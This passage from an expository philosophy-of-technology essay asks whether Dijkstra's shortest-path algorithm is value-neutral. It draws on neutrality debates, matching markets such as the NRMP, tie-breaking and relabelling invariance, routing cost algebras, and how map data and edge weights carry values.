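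Miller rejects both premises. Values can have an effect without anyone noticing them. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, but most passers-by don't notice this. To identify values, Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

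Although Miller argues against the neutrality thesis, Dijkstra's algorithm does well by this standard. The proof of correctness justifies each of its steps. Suppose a programmer added a line that made every road through a wealthy suburb five minutes longer. The proof would not justify that line, and a reader of the program could point to it in the way Pitt demands.

Winner thought that artefacts could be political in two ways. The politics may belong to a particular object, as with the Long Island overpasses, while other overpasses are harmless. Or it may belong to a whole type of technology. His best-known example is the atom bomb, which requires a strict chain of command wherever it exists. An army and a bicycle courier cooperative can both use Dijkstra's algorithm without changing how they make decisions, so the algorithm is not political in this second way. A particular navigation program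 could still be political in the first way.

Winner's example would not settle whether Dijkstra's algorithm is neutral, even if the history were undisputed. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, interprets the strong version of the neutrality thesis as saying that artefacts *necessarily* embody no moral values. A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute that thesis, but many artefacts could still be neutral.

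It isn't clear that an algorithm is an artefact. Miller limits the discussion to material objects, which excludes a set of rules. Heyndels gives two common criteria for an artefact: people made it intentionally, and it has a function. Dijkstra's algorithm seems to satisfy both, since he deliberately worked it out to find short routes. However, the researchers at the Case Institute described an equivalent method within about a year of his demonstration. That seems more like mathematicians independently discovering the same theorem than people making an artefact. If people discover algorithms rather than make them, the thesis doesn't apply to algorithms.

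Whether the algorithm is an artefact makes little difference to the verdict. If it is one, its function is to find a least sum, which is not a moral value. A sea dike, an example Miller takes from other philosophers, is different because its function of preventing floods is hard to separate from the value of safety. A copy of a navigation app on a phone is more clearly an artefact than the algorithm, given Miller's argument that no content can exist without material to store or display it.

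### Technologies that change the costs of options

The philosopher David Morrow also argues against the neutrality thesis, but defines it by consequences. According to a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an invention is neutral in Morrow's sense if it can have bad consequences only when people have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance, and if it meets a matching condition for good consequences.

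Morrow thinks that many inventions fail this test because they make some options easier. For example, a woman who lives three hours from New York goes to her local theatre because an evening on Broadway would take nine hours in all. If a new high-speed train cuts this to five hours, Broadway may become the better choice. This is harmless, but easier options can do damage when many people choose them. Industrial fishing equipment makes it so easy to take too many fish that crews who only want to earn a living may together destroy the stock.

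Route planning fits this pattern. Drivers once needed local knowledge to find a quick way through back streets, but a route planner can now find one in a second. Wanting to get home is not a vicious preference, even if the drivers' cars together make life worse for the people who live on those streets. If they do, the route planner is not neutral in Morrow's sense, and neither is Dijkstra's algorithm, because it helped make such calculations fast. The same applies to any other method that is fast enough for the job.

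On this definition a rifle can come out better than a route planner. Murderers have vicious preferences, so murders don't count against the neutrality of the rifle, whereas harm from ordinary drivers does count against the route planner. (An arms race between frightened but decent neighbours would count against the rifle.)

The IEET commentary questions whether users are as innocent as Morrow's argument requires, since someone who knows about overfishing and keeps fishing anyway deserves some blame. On Morrow's definition, the harm drivers cause doesn't count against the route planner if they don't know they are part of a problem, or if they know and are to blame. The route planner therefore counts as non-neutral only if drivers know about the problem and still do nothing seriously wrong, which seems plausible for one car on a public road. The commentary adds that technology can also make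 good options cheaper, such as distributing medicines, so "non-neutral" need not mean "harmful".

The dispute is still open. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess the debate between Morrow and Pitt and describe the moral status of technology as long contested.

The verdicts in the table apply only to the rules of Dijkstra's algorithm. Morrow's definition and Pitt's thesis have separate rows. For each sense of "neutral", the last column gives something that is not neutral in that sense.

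| "Neutral" means that | Is Dijkstra's algorithm neutral? | Not neutral in this sense |
|---|---|---|
| the output does not depend on who runs it | Yes, with a fixed rule for ties | A shop that sets prices by the customer's phone |
| no value outside the aim affects the result | Yes, apart from ties, if the aim is the least total weight | A search engine that aims at relevance |
| designers with different values have no reason to design it differently | Yes, apart from ties, if only the output counts | A heart-scan program with a built-in threshold |
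| it does not discriminate unfairly | Yes, but only because the rules alone give nobody a good or a burden | Alphabetical order for handing out scarce goods |
| it embodies no values as an artefact | Yes, if it is an artefact at all | Overpasses built low to keep out buses |
| its bad effects come only from vicious or ignorant users | Probably not | Industrial fishing equipment |

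## Can a procedure that always gives the same answer still favour someone?

Janowicz's argument relies partly on the fact that anyone who runs Dijkstra's algorithm again on the same data gets the same path. This is not good evidence of neutrality, because a fixed rule can favour the same people every time, even when all its data are accurate. This happens with school registers, the market for junior doctors and, in a small way, Dijkstra's algorithm itself.

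### Alphabetical order in Toronto

In the 2020/2021 school year, school boards in the Toronto area had to form classes for pupils who attended online. According to Stinson, they filled the classes in alphabetical order of surname. Hiring enough teachers took longer than planned, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had no teacher at first. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of whom were Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons.

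Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those who identified as white. Toronto's figures may differ, but a ninefold gap makes the end of the alphabet a rough proxy for ethnicity. Still, about 93% of Asian families have other initials, so a delay for those three letters would not affect them.

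Sorting people by surname does no harm when it doesn't affect how they are treated. Stinson once supervised a university mathematics exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where about 80 students had surnames beginning with Z and all but one of them were Asian. They had the same desks, lighting and paper as everyone else. In Toronto the same rule determined who got a teacher first, so it denied some pupils a good on inappropriate grounds, which fits Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of unfair discrimination.

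Better data would not have helped, because the surnames were correct. As Stinson points out, "fixing" them would mean forcing new names on people. The boards could have changed the rule instead. If they had formed the classes and then drawn lots to decide which got the first teachers, the Z class would have had the same chance as any other, though its pupils would still all have had the same outcome. Drawing lots among the pupils before forming the classes would have avoided that too.

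A defender of neutral algorithms can reply that sorting only produced a list, and that people decided to hand out teachers from the top of it. This is a reasonable defence of sorting, but it doesn't show that a deterministic procedure must be neutral. The boards' whole procedure could have been just as deterministic, and it would have made the same pupils wait every time.

### Students, hospitals and who proposes

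A more realistic example than alphabetical order is an algorithm that mathematicians designed with fairness in mind. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, first published in 1962, Gale and Shapley (2013) looked for a good way to assign applicants to colleges when each side ranks the other. They called an assignment unstable if an applicant and a college that are not matched would both prefer each other to what they got, since the two could then make their own arrangement.

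Their procedure, deferred acceptance, always finds a stable assignment. With students and hospitals it works like this:

1. Every student applies to their first choice.
2. Each hospital provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Every rejected student applies to their next choice, and each hospital chooses again from the new applicants and those it already holds.
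4. When no rejected student has anywhere left to apply, the provisional matches become final.

The hospitals can also make the offers, with each student holding the best offer so far. Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, are applying to two hospitals, North and South, which have one place each. Ana prefers North and Ben prefers South, but North prefers Ben and South prefers Ana.

| Who proposes | Result | Students get | Hospitals get |
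|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Ana–North, Ben–South | their first choices | their second choices |
| Hospitals | Ana–South, Ben–North | their second choices | their first choices |

In both versions, everyone on the receiving side gets exactly one proposal in the first round, so nobody is rejected and the procedure ends. Both results are stable because everyone on one side has their first choice and so has no reason to switch. Both versions are deterministic and use the same rankings, and they differ only in who proposes.

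Gale and Shapley proved that the proposing side always does at least as well as in any other stable assignment. A hospital is *possible* for a student if some stable assignment sends the student there. Suppose students propose, and North, which has one place, rejects Ana because it holds Ben, whom it ranks higher. Suppose also that this is the first time a student has been rejected by a possible hospital. Since North is possible for Ana, some stable assignment sends her there and Ben elsewhere. But only hospitals that were impossible for Ben have rejected him so far, so he prefers North to any other hospital possible for him. Ben and North would therefore prefer each other to what that assignment gives them, which contradicts its being stable. So no student is ever rejected by a possible hospital.

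A compromise may exist that neither version finds. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, with three men and three women, the men get their first choices and the women their last if the men propose, and the reverse happens if the women propose. A third stable arrangement gives all six their second choice.

Unlike a shortest distance, a stable assignment need not be unique, so two algorithms can both solve the stated problem and still treat people differently. Gale and Shapley saw that they needed a further principle to choose between stable assignments, and they openly favoured students because "colleges exist for the students rather than the other way around". They defined an "optimal" assignment as the stable one that is best for every applicant. With the problem defined this way, all exact algorithms agree, as they do on shortest distances, but the preference for students is now part of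 the definition.

### The change to the US residency match

The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) fills about 20,000 hospital training posts for new doctors in the United States each year. It has used a central procedure since the early 1950s. Before that, hospitals had been hiring students earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s they typically hired two years in advance. For most of the matching, the procedure had hospitals propose to students.

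*The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson 1999) describes how students began to lose confidence in the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) in the mid-1990s. Student groups and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen Health Research Group campaigned for a change to the algorithm or to the advice the NRMP gave applicants. They were concerned that the algorithm favoured employers and that applicants might gain by submitting false rankings.

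In the small market above, Ana can gain from a false ranking when hospitals propose. Suppose she lists only North, her first choice, and leaves out South, her second. She rejects South's offer, so South makes one to Ben. Ben prefers South, so he drops North, and North then makes its offer to Ana. This is risky, since an applicant who lists too few hospitals can end up with no post. When applicants propose, no applicant can gain by misreporting their own preferences, at least in a simple market without complications such as couples who want jobs near each other. Hospitals sometimes still can. If North lists only Ben, it rejects Ana, she displaces Ben at South, and he then applies to North.

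In 1995 the NRMP's board commissioned the economist Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson of National Matching Services to design a new algorithm. They aimed for stable matchings "as favorable as possible to applicants". The board voted to adopt the new algorithm in May 1997, and the NRMP first used it in March 1998.

In *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, Roth and Peranson (1997) ran both algorithms on the rankings from five earlier years. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants, or at most about two dozen a year, would have received a different post. Most of them did better when applicants proposed. About 0.5% of the training programmes were affected, and most of these did worse, but in two of the five years slightly more gained than lost. Couples and linked posts explain the exceptions, because one applicant's better match can set off a chain of changes elsewhere.

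The two-hospital market greatly exaggerates the usual effect. Applicants often agree on which hospitals are most desirable, and hospitals on which applicants are, which leaves fewer stable assignments to choose from. Limited interviewing also reduces the number. In simulations with more than 10,000 applicants who each ranked 15 hospitals, fewer than 0.1% got a different result from the two versions, even when their preferences had nothing in common. In a market with about 100 posts and lists of no more than ten, about 2% did. But the direction of the effect was known in advance, and the board still had to decide which side should benefit.

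Some inequality in the match does not depend on which side proposes. INFORMS's *Fair Matching Systems Can Still Produce Unequal Outcomes, New Research Finds* (2026) reports a study of more than 1,700 medical students in a simulated match and 66 interviews. Women were more likely than men to submit rankings that hurt their own chances, and men were more likely to look for extra information about how the algorithm works. The researchers traced the disparity to this difference in understanding. The rankings, which are the algorithm's input data, did not express what the students wanted, so the study fits the view that bias enters outside the algorithm.

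### Two tied routes

Dijkstra's algorithm contains a similar hidden choice when two routes tie. In the earlier drive from S to T, if the edge B-T takes 7 minutes instead of 6, the routes through A and through B both take 12 minutes, and the one through C still takes 14.

The algorithm settles S and then B, which gives T a tentative distance of 5 + 7 = 12. Next it settles A and finds another route to T, also of length 6 + 6 = 12. If the program updates T only when the new distance is less than the old one, it keeps the route through B, but if it also updates when the two are equal, it switches to the route through A. The two programs differ by one character (`<` or `<=`), and both are deterministic and exact.

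Dijkstra's 1959 paper uses the first rule, under which a new connection replaces the old one only if it is shorter. Among tied routes to a destination, "strictly less" always keeps the one whose last intermediate stop is nearest to the start, while "less than or equal" always picks the one whose last intermediate stop is farthest from it, unless those stops are equally far away.

If all four edges on the routes through A and B take 6 minutes each, A and B are equally far from S, and the 1959 paper does not specify which to settle first. In practice, the choice often depends on how the program stores the graph. *Shortest non-separating st-path on chordal graphs* (2021) points out that many implementations go through the edges at a vertex in a fixed order. The route may then depend on which road somebody entered into the data first.

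Exact ties are probably rare on a road map with travel times in fractions of a second, but they are common in a street grid with equal blocks or a computer network where every link counts as 1. Engineers choose tie-breaking rules for such networks for technical reasons. In *Restorable Shortest Path Tiebreaking for Edge-Faulty Graphs*, Bodwin and Parter (2021) study rules that let a network replace a broken route by joining two routes it has already stored. On a square of four equal links, like S, A, T and B, this cannot always work if the stored route between two points must be the same in both directions. Bodwin and Parter proved that if the two directions may differ, a suitable rule exists for every undirected network with equal links. Being able to replace broken routes this way is a good reason to prefer one tie-breaking rule to another, but it isn't part of the aim of finding a shortest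 path.

### Why no single-path rule can ignore names

It would be natural to look for a better tie-breaking rule, one that ignores arbitrary facts such as the names of vertices. The property it would need is relabelling invariance: renaming the inputs changes nothing in the output except the names. Write G for a weighted graph with a marked start and destination, f(G) for the path that a rule returns, and π for a renaming of the vertices. The rule has the property if, for every G and every π,

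f(π(G)) = π(f(G))

The condition requires that renaming the vertices and then computing the route give the same result as computing the route and then renaming its vertices. No deterministic rule that always returns a single shortest path can satisfy this. To see why, let G be the square in which S-A, A-T, S-B and B-T each take 6 minutes, and let π swap the names A and B.

1. The swap leaves the graph unchanged, so π(G) = G. The edge S-A of 6 minutes becomes an edge S-B of 6 minutes, which was already there, and the same goes for the other three.
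2. A deterministic rule gives the same output for the same input, so f(π(G)) = f(G).
3. If the rule also satisfied relabelling invariance, f(π(G)) would equal π(f(G)), and therefore f(G) = π(f(G)).
4. But f(G) is either S-A-T or S-B-T, and the swap turns each of these into the other. So f(G) cannot equal π(f(G)).

The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it applies to every exact algorithm, not just Dijkstra's. It does assume that the rule is deterministic. On this graph, a rule that always returns the same single path must favour one road over an identical one. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion drawn in the argument from repetition.

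A real program reads the map from a file, in which one road has to come first. If the order of the lines decides the route, two files that describe the same map can produce different routes, so the program is deterministic for files but not for maps.

Distances satisfy relabelling invariance. Renaming the vertices pairs every path with one that has the same edge weights, and so the same total, which leaves the smallest total unchanged. In the square, it is 12 minutes whatever the vertices are called. An algorithm that returns only distances therefore passes the test, but it can fail if it must also return one route.

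The same reasoning applies to Ana and Ben's market. If we rename Ana as North, North as Ben, Ben as South and South as Ana, the list of who prefers whom stays the same, but each of the two stable assignments turns into the other. A deterministic rule that returns a single stable assignment in this market therefore cannot treat students and hospitals alike.

Roth and Peranson in effect ran a relabelling test on real data. The old NRMP algorithm processed training programmes in order of their code numbers, so they reversed the order. In the year with the largest difference, 4 of 3,662 programmes and 4 of 22,353 applicants got a different match. The order mattered only because of complications such as couples, and it did not appear to help any particular kind of applicant or programme.

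That last finding matters more than the failure of invariance. An arbitrary name does little harm if it is unrelated to anything else about the people concerned. Surnames in Toronto were related to ethnicity, and vertex numbers could be related to location. If a mapping company numbered a city's junctions district by district, a rule that favours low numbers would resolve ties between routes towards the same districts every time.

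### Ways out of a tie

One reply is to return all the shortest paths. The set that contains S-A-T and S-B-T stays the same when A and B swap names, so this rule is deterministic and satisfies relabelling invariance. The set can become very large. Twenty such squares in a row have 2²⁰ shortest paths, more than a million, but a program can store them compactly by recording every tied predecessor of a vertex instead of just one. Computer networks can also use several paths at once, and *High-Performance Routing with Multipathing and Path Diversity in Ethernet and HPC Networks* (2020) describes "equal-cost multipathing" as an extension of shortest-path routing for this purpose. A single car can take only one route, though, so somebody still has to choose.

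Another reply is to choose at random. With a fair coin, the roads through A and B each have a one-in-two chance, and swapping their names leaves those chances unchanged. *Improved Distance Sensitivity Oracles with Subcubic Preprocessing Time* (2020) mentions the common method of adding a small random amount to every edge weight so that ties almost certainly disappear. It also describes an alternative, putting the edges in an arbitrary fixed order, which is deterministic and so cannot satisfy invariance. Computers often produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value. If that value is the same on every run, the choice is deterministic too, and the proof applies.

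A company could also choose between the two roads for a reason, such as sending drivers past fewer homes. The roads would then no longer be tied. But the company would have decided that homes matter, which the stated problem of finding the shortest path did not require.

Voting theory has a close parallel. A voting rule is *anonymous* if it doesn't matter which voter cast which ballot, and *neutral* if swapping two candidates on every ballot swaps them in the result. Suppose Kim votes for X and Lee for Y. Swapping the candidates on both ballots gives Kim's vote to Y and Lee's to X. Under a neutral rule, the winner must then change, but under an anonymous rule, the winner must stay the same, because each candidate still has one vote. So no deterministic rule that always picks a single winner can be both anonymous and neutral.

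Committees avoid this problem by dropping one of the conditions. They drop anonymity if they give the chair a casting vote, neutrality if they keep the sitting member in office, determinism if they draw lots, and the single winner if they declare a tie. In route planning, the roads take the place of the candidates. Dijkstra's algorithm is anonymous because it has no input for who the driver is, but it isn't neutral in the voting theorist's sense if it has to return one route by a fixed rule.

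## Which preferences can a shortest-path algorithm not represent?

Tie-breaking rules matter only for routes that are equally short. Using a shortest-path algorithm is a design choice with wider effects, because the algorithm serves only aims of a certain form. In the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), the cost of a link can be travel time, money or any other disutility "which can be added across links". Many sensible preferences don't add up across links. Someone who has to reach the airport before check-in closes may not care whether the trip takes 30 minutes or 50, as long as they arrive in time.

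### Why sums work

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the best path it has found to each vertex and discards the others. This is safe because of subpath optimality: as in the Rotterdam example, every prefix (initial stretch) of a shortest path is itself shortest. For a general proof, take a shortest path from s to z that passes through v. Call the part up to v P₁ and the rest P₂, and let Q be any other path from s to v. Since Q followed by P₂ also leads from s to z, it can't be shorter than the original path:

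length(P₁) + length(P₂) ≤ length(Q) + length(P₂)

Subtracting length(P₂) from both sides leaves length(P₁) ≤ length(Q), so P₁ is a shortest path to v. We can subtract it because the rest of the trip has the same length however the driver got to v.

### What other aims need

A path's cost need not be a sum. Sobrinho (2005), in *An Algebraic Theory of Dynamic Network Routing*, uses an algebra in which other operations can take the place of addition. Two properties matter most:

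- **Monotonicity:** extending a path never makes it better.
- **Isotonicity:** extending two paths by the same edge preserves their ranking.

Monotonicity allows the algorithm to settle a vertex permanently, and isotonicity allows it to discard all but the best path to that vertex. Adding weights always preserves the ranking of paths, as isotonicity requires, but a negative edge weight violates monotonicity, which is why the edge of −3 in the earlier example led to a wrong answer.

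Dijkstra's algorithm needs both properties to guarantee optimal paths. *Algebra and algorithms for QoS path computation and hop-by-hop routing* (Sobrinho, 2002) shows that isotonicity is necessary and sufficient for a generalised Dijkstra's algorithm to find optimal paths within an algebra of this kind. *A Coalgebraic Dijkstra Algorithm* (Sanada, Montacute and colleagues, 2026) builds the preservation of rankings into its definition of a problem, and proves that the algorithm is then correct on every graph if and only if extending a path never improves it.

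Widest-path routing has both properties, although it doesn't add anything up. Suppose a tall lorry needs the route from S to T with the most headroom, meaning the one whose lowest bridge is highest. Say the lowest bridge is 4.0 metres high on the route through A, 3.5 through B and 4.1 through C. Adding a bridge to a route never increases its headroom. If one route to a junction has at least as much headroom as another, it still does after both continue under the same bridge. Dijkstra's algorithm therefore works if it is changed to settle the place with the most headroom first. It sends the lorry through C, the slowest of the three routes in the original example.

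Strictly speaking, subpath optimality fails when routes are ranked by their lowest headroom. If every route passes under a very low bridge just before the destination, a route can be the best overall even though its first part has less headroom than another way to the same point. The algorithm still works because at least one best route is also a best route to every point along it.

Sanada and colleagues list other aims the algorithm can handle, such as finding the most reliable path by multiplying the probabilities that each link works. It can't handle finding the longest path or discounting later costs. Suppose the rest of a trip costs 10, and a new first leg costs 1 but halves the weight of everything after it. The longer trip then costs 1 + 5 = 6, so adding a leg lowers the total cost. If later costs count for more, as with an interest rate, adding a leg can't lower the total, and the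 algorithm works.

Engineers have used cost formulas that fail these conditions. Sobrinho's 2005 paper shows that the composite cost used by the Interior Gateway Routing Protocol, a set of rules for directing internet traffic, doesn't lead to optimal paths. That cost combines the sum of the link delays on a path with the lowest bandwidth of any link. Suppose the cost is the total delay plus 10 divided by the lowest bandwidth. A path with delay 1 and bandwidth 1 costs 11, and a path with delay 5 and bandwidth 2 costs 10, so the second is better. If both continue over a link with delay 1 and bandwidth 1, they cost 12 and 16, so the first is now better.

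Specialists can also get the conditions wrong. In a talk on image processing, *Path-value functions for which Dijkstra's algorithm returns optimal mapping*, Ciesielski (2018) reported that conditions published in 2004 as sufficient for the algorithm to work were not sufficient, although the practical conclusions seemed to hold.

### Money and time

When drivers care about both tolls and minutes, somebody has to convert one into the other. Henig (1994), in *Efficient Interactive Methods for a Class of Multiattribute Shortest Path Problems*, proved that under common conditions, an algorithm can build best routes from best partial routes if and only if the traveller's preferences fit a linear formula, such as minutes plus half the toll in euros. The exchange rate has to stay the same throughout the trip.

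Henig suggests asking travellers whether the money and time they have already spent could affect their choice of the remaining route. A driver with a €10 toll budget would say yes, because they might pay €6 to save 20 minutes when they have the full €10 left, but can't when they have only €4. Someone who finds each further euro a little more painful to spend than the last would also say yes. No constant exchange rate between money and time represents either person's preferences exactly.

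### When leaving later means arriving earlier

In the earlier example from Bellenguez and colleagues, taking the detour to V gives the fastest route because the slow last road becomes quick at minute 2. The direct road still reaches V sooner, so the first part of the fastest route isn't the fastest way to V. Subpath optimality therefore fails, and Dijkstra's algorithm wrongly discards the detour.

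The repair is to require that every road be first in, first out. If c(t) is the time it takes to cross a road after entering it at time t, the condition is that

t₁ + c(t₁) < t₂ + c(t₂) whenever t₁ < t₂.

Suppose a driver could reach the last road of a fastest route earlier by going another way. Under this condition, the driver would also leave that road earlier, so the original route wasn't the fastest. The same argument works for every earlier road, which restores subpath optimality. The algorithm then needs only a small change, which is to use each road's crossing time at the moment the driver reaches it.

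Without the condition, the problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, and finding one would also provide such methods for many other problems for which none is known. Bellenguez and colleagues cite a short paper by Zeitz (2022), *NP-hardness of shortest path problems in networks …*, for this result. Many papers had credited it to a 1990 article that stated it without proof. The proof was in an unpublished manuscript that Zeitz could obtain only by contacting its authors personally.

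Zeitz's proof turns a number puzzle into a road network. For example, the puzzle might be to decide whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to exactly 12. The network then has three stages in a row, each with a choice between a road that takes no time and a slower one, and the slower roads take 3, 5 and 9 minutes respectively. The final road takes no time if the driver enters it at exactly minute 12, and 13 minutes otherwise. The driver can arrive by minute 12 only by choosing delays that add up to 12, here 3 and 9. A fast method for every such network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and this puzzle is known to be NP-hard.

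The proof assumes that drivers may not wait. If they can wait anywhere for as long as they like, arriving early is never a disadvantage, and the ordinary method works again. Zeitz gives the example of a tunnel that opens only at certain times and points out that cars can't park just anywhere.

Adding a constant cost, such as a toll, to time-dependent travel times is enough to make finding the best route NP-hard, according to the survey *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015). For example, a toll road might get a driver to a junction before rush hour, while a free road gets them there just after it starts, and which is better depends on the roads ahead. The survey also reports that a heuristic for this problem makes negligible errors in practice, so the worst-case difficulty need not affect a typical driver.

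### A ten-minute deadline

Uncertain travel times create a different difficulty. Suppose two roads lead from S to B. Road X always takes 5 minutes, while road Y takes 4 or 8 minutes with equal probability. The drive from B takes another 6 minutes to T or 5 to U. A driver leaving S wants to arrive within 10 minutes.

| Road to B | Total time to T | Chance of reaching T on time | Total time to U | Chance of reaching U on time |
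|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 10 or 14 | 1/2 | 9 or 13 | 1/2 |

The driver should take Y to get to T and X to get to U. No fixed edge weights can produce both answers. The road from B to T adds the same weight to both routes to T, so the algorithm picks Y only if Y has a lower weight than X. By the same reasoning, it picks X for U only if X has a lower weight than Y. Someone could use different weights for each destination, but they would need to know the right route before choosing the weights.

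If the weights are average travel times, X counts as 5 minutes and Y as 6, so the algorithm always picks X. Drivers to T then arrive after 11 minutes and are late every time.

Nikolova, Kelner and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Shortest Paths Via Quasi-convex Maximization*, study the same aim on roads whose travel times are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If a route's average times add up to M and its variances (a measure of spread) add up to V, the best route for a deadline t is the one with the largest value of

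(t − M) / √V

M and V are both sums over the edges, but this ratio is not. The driver's attitude to uncertainty depends on how much time is left. Someone with minutes to spare wants a predictable road, while someone who is running late needs to risk a less predictable one that might get them there on time.

A shortest-path algorithm can represent some attitudes to risk. *Path Preferences and Optimal Paths in Probabilistic Networks* (Eiger, Mirchandani and Soroush, 1985) showed that a Dijkstra-type algorithm works if the traveller's utility is linear or exponential in time. Linear utility amounts to minimising the average time, and exponential utility means a constant aversion to risk. In the exponential case, if travel times are independent, each road can get the weight (1/k) · ln E(e^(k·time)), where E is the average and a larger k means more caution. With k = 0.1, Y counts as about 6.2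 minutes instead of 6 and X still counts as 5, so this cautious driver takes X whatever lies beyond B. Nikolova and colleagues credit Loui with proving that linear and exponential utilities are the only ones that split into separate edge costs.

### Encoding the preference in a larger graph

A defender of shortest-path algorithms can reply that a vertex can represent more than a place. In the example with the slow last road, one could split V into two vertices, "V at minute 1" and "V at minute 2". Dijkstra's algorithm would then keep both and find the arrival at minute 3. For the driver with €10, each vertex could represent a place and the amount of money left.

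The drawback is that the graph gets larger. For travel times in whole minutes, Zeitz gives a method whose number of steps grows with the number of road segments multiplied by the minutes available. A million segments and a ten-hour limit would need about 600 million steps, or 36 billion if times are measured in seconds. Bellenguez and colleagues note that the larger graph can even be infinite if times can take any real value.

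To handle deadlines, the program has to keep more than one path at each place. *Path Planning under Time-Dependent Uncertainty* (2013) proposes discarding a path only if another is at least as likely to have arrived by every possible time. In the example, Y is more likely to have arrived by minute 4 (1/2 against 0), but X is more likely to have arrived by minute 5 (1 against 1/2). The program therefore keeps both and finds the right road for T and for U. However, the number of paths it has to keep can grow exponentially.

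Another option is to let drivers change their route on the way. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) computes the best chance of arriving on time for every combination of place and time left, which takes much less work than comparing all routes. But the result is a set of instructions such as "turn left if you have at least six minutes" rather than a fixed route. *Tractable Pathfinding for the Stochastic On-Time Arrival Problem* (2014) uses these chances as optimistic estimates to guide an exact search for the best fixed route.

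Nikolova and colleagues instead run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm many times, weighting the edges by a different mix of average time and variance each time, and pick the route most likely to be on time. This method is exact if at least one route's average time is within the deadline. In the worst case, the number of runs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of vertices, but small random changes to the data make such cases very unlikely.

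### A value in the algorithm or a limit on its use?

This restriction is arguably a value. Lev, Tennenholtz and Zohar (2016), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Routing*, derive shortest-path routing from a few axioms, one of which is that lengthening two rival paths by the same amount should not change the choice between them. The driver with the deadline rejects this, since T is one minute farther than U by either road and that minute reverses the choice. Lev and colleagues say their approach "makes explicit the choices made when selecting one over the other". Anyone who picks a shortest-path algorithm has accepted its axioms, perhaps without knowing it. The people who would reject them may also share circumstances, such as inflexible working hours. A nurse who loses pay for clocking in late has a deadline, while an office worker with flexible hours may be happy with the lowest average time.

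However, the restriction applies to the form of an aim much more than to its content. A haulier who wants speed and a resident who wants fewer lorries near homes can both express their aims as sums. Dijkstra did not decide to exclude deadlines. His algorithm is proved correct only for certain ways of scoring a route, and using it with others is a mistake. Shortest-path algorithms can still help drivers who have deadlines, since Nikolova and colleagues' method runs one repeatedly to find routes for them.

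The restriction is therefore better described as a limit on the algorithm's proper use. A value judgement enters when someone replaces a preference the algorithm can't represent with one it can. If a company promises to get people to work on time but minimises average travel time because that takes less computation, then saving computation, an external value in Phillips-Brown's sense, has overridden the aim. Designers with different values could reasonably disagree about that substitution, even if they agree about how to find a least sum.

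Such a substitution is easy to make without noticing, because the algorithm still returns a route that is optimal for the weights it received. Bellenguez and colleagues therefore want developers to understand the proofs well enough to see what still holds when they add a feature. When the driver has a deadline, the proof fails at the subtraction of P₂, because the value of the last stretch depends on how much time is left.

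## How do values enter through the map and the edge weights?

Edge weights can represent a dislike of tolls, hills or traffic past people's homes, though no fixed set of weights can represent a deadline. Somebody has to set the weights and decide which roads are on the map, and Dijkstra's algorithm checks neither decision.

### What the map includes

Suppose the five places in the running example are in a town centre and the six numbers are walking times. An 8-minute footpath links S to T, but nobody has mapped it, so the algorithm returns the 11-minute route through B. This answer is still correct, because the proof is about shortest paths in the graph, not in the town.

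A wheelchair user may have the opposite problem, a link on the map that they can't use. If the map doesn't record steps between B and T, the algorithm's route leads the user to the foot of the steps. If the map does record them, the program can delete the edge B-T for this user, and the same algorithm returns the route through A. Kerbs are harder to handle because some wheelchair users can manage a low kerb and others can't, so the program has to get this information from the user or rely on an assumption. *HappyRouting* (2024), a paper on car navigation that takes drivers' emotions into account, classifies accessibility needs as an objective that depends on the user, and distance as one that depends only on the surroundings.

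Coverage also depends on who shares data. In *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably*, Maguire credits local governments and public authorities with the data that let Google Maps show cycle lanes in cities such as Hamburg and Milan. Where authorities don't share this data, the map may leave out lanes that cyclists use.

Some maps are wrong. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from Google's road data. In Nottingham, the map marked a stretch of road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so drivers got a long, narrow detour. In Spokane, Washington, it marked a road as drivable although flexible posts stood in the way. A stretch of road in Syracuse, New York, closes only occasionally, so neither "open" nor "closed" is always right.

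Other disagreements about the map come from political disputes rather than errors. In *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI*, Janowicz mentions the disputed borders of Kashmir and notes that a few data frameworks can store contradictory statements about them. But to compute a route across a disputed border, the program has to treat the road as either open or closed.

Someone also has to choose a weight for streets with no data. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) plans walks by how safe the streets seem. It multiplies the length of each street by a factor of at least 1.0, and gives streets without a safety rating a factor of 1.5. An unrated street of 200 metres therefore counts as 300 metres, which sends some walkers along other streets. A factor of 1.0 would also be a guess, because it would treat every unrated street as if it were as safe as the safest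 ones. In Huddersfield, the weighting added 1.4% to walks of 3 to 6 kilometres and almost nothing to shorter ones.

### Avoiding "dangerous" areas

Ahead of the 2016 Olympics, Waze let drivers in Rio de Janeiro choose to avoid high-crime areas. *Beautiful…but at What Cost?* (Johnson, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company chose 25 areas, some as small as a block, with above-average rates of homicide, car robbery or drug trafficking. It left out areas where many of its users drove, assuming those drivers considered them safe. In Israel, Waze by default steered drivers around certain settlements that Israelis may not legally enter.

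Critics object that routing around high-crime areas reinforces stereotypes and takes traffic, including potential customers, away from poorer districts. Johnson and colleagues add that people who never see a district may form a distorted idea of it, as people can in an online filter bubble.

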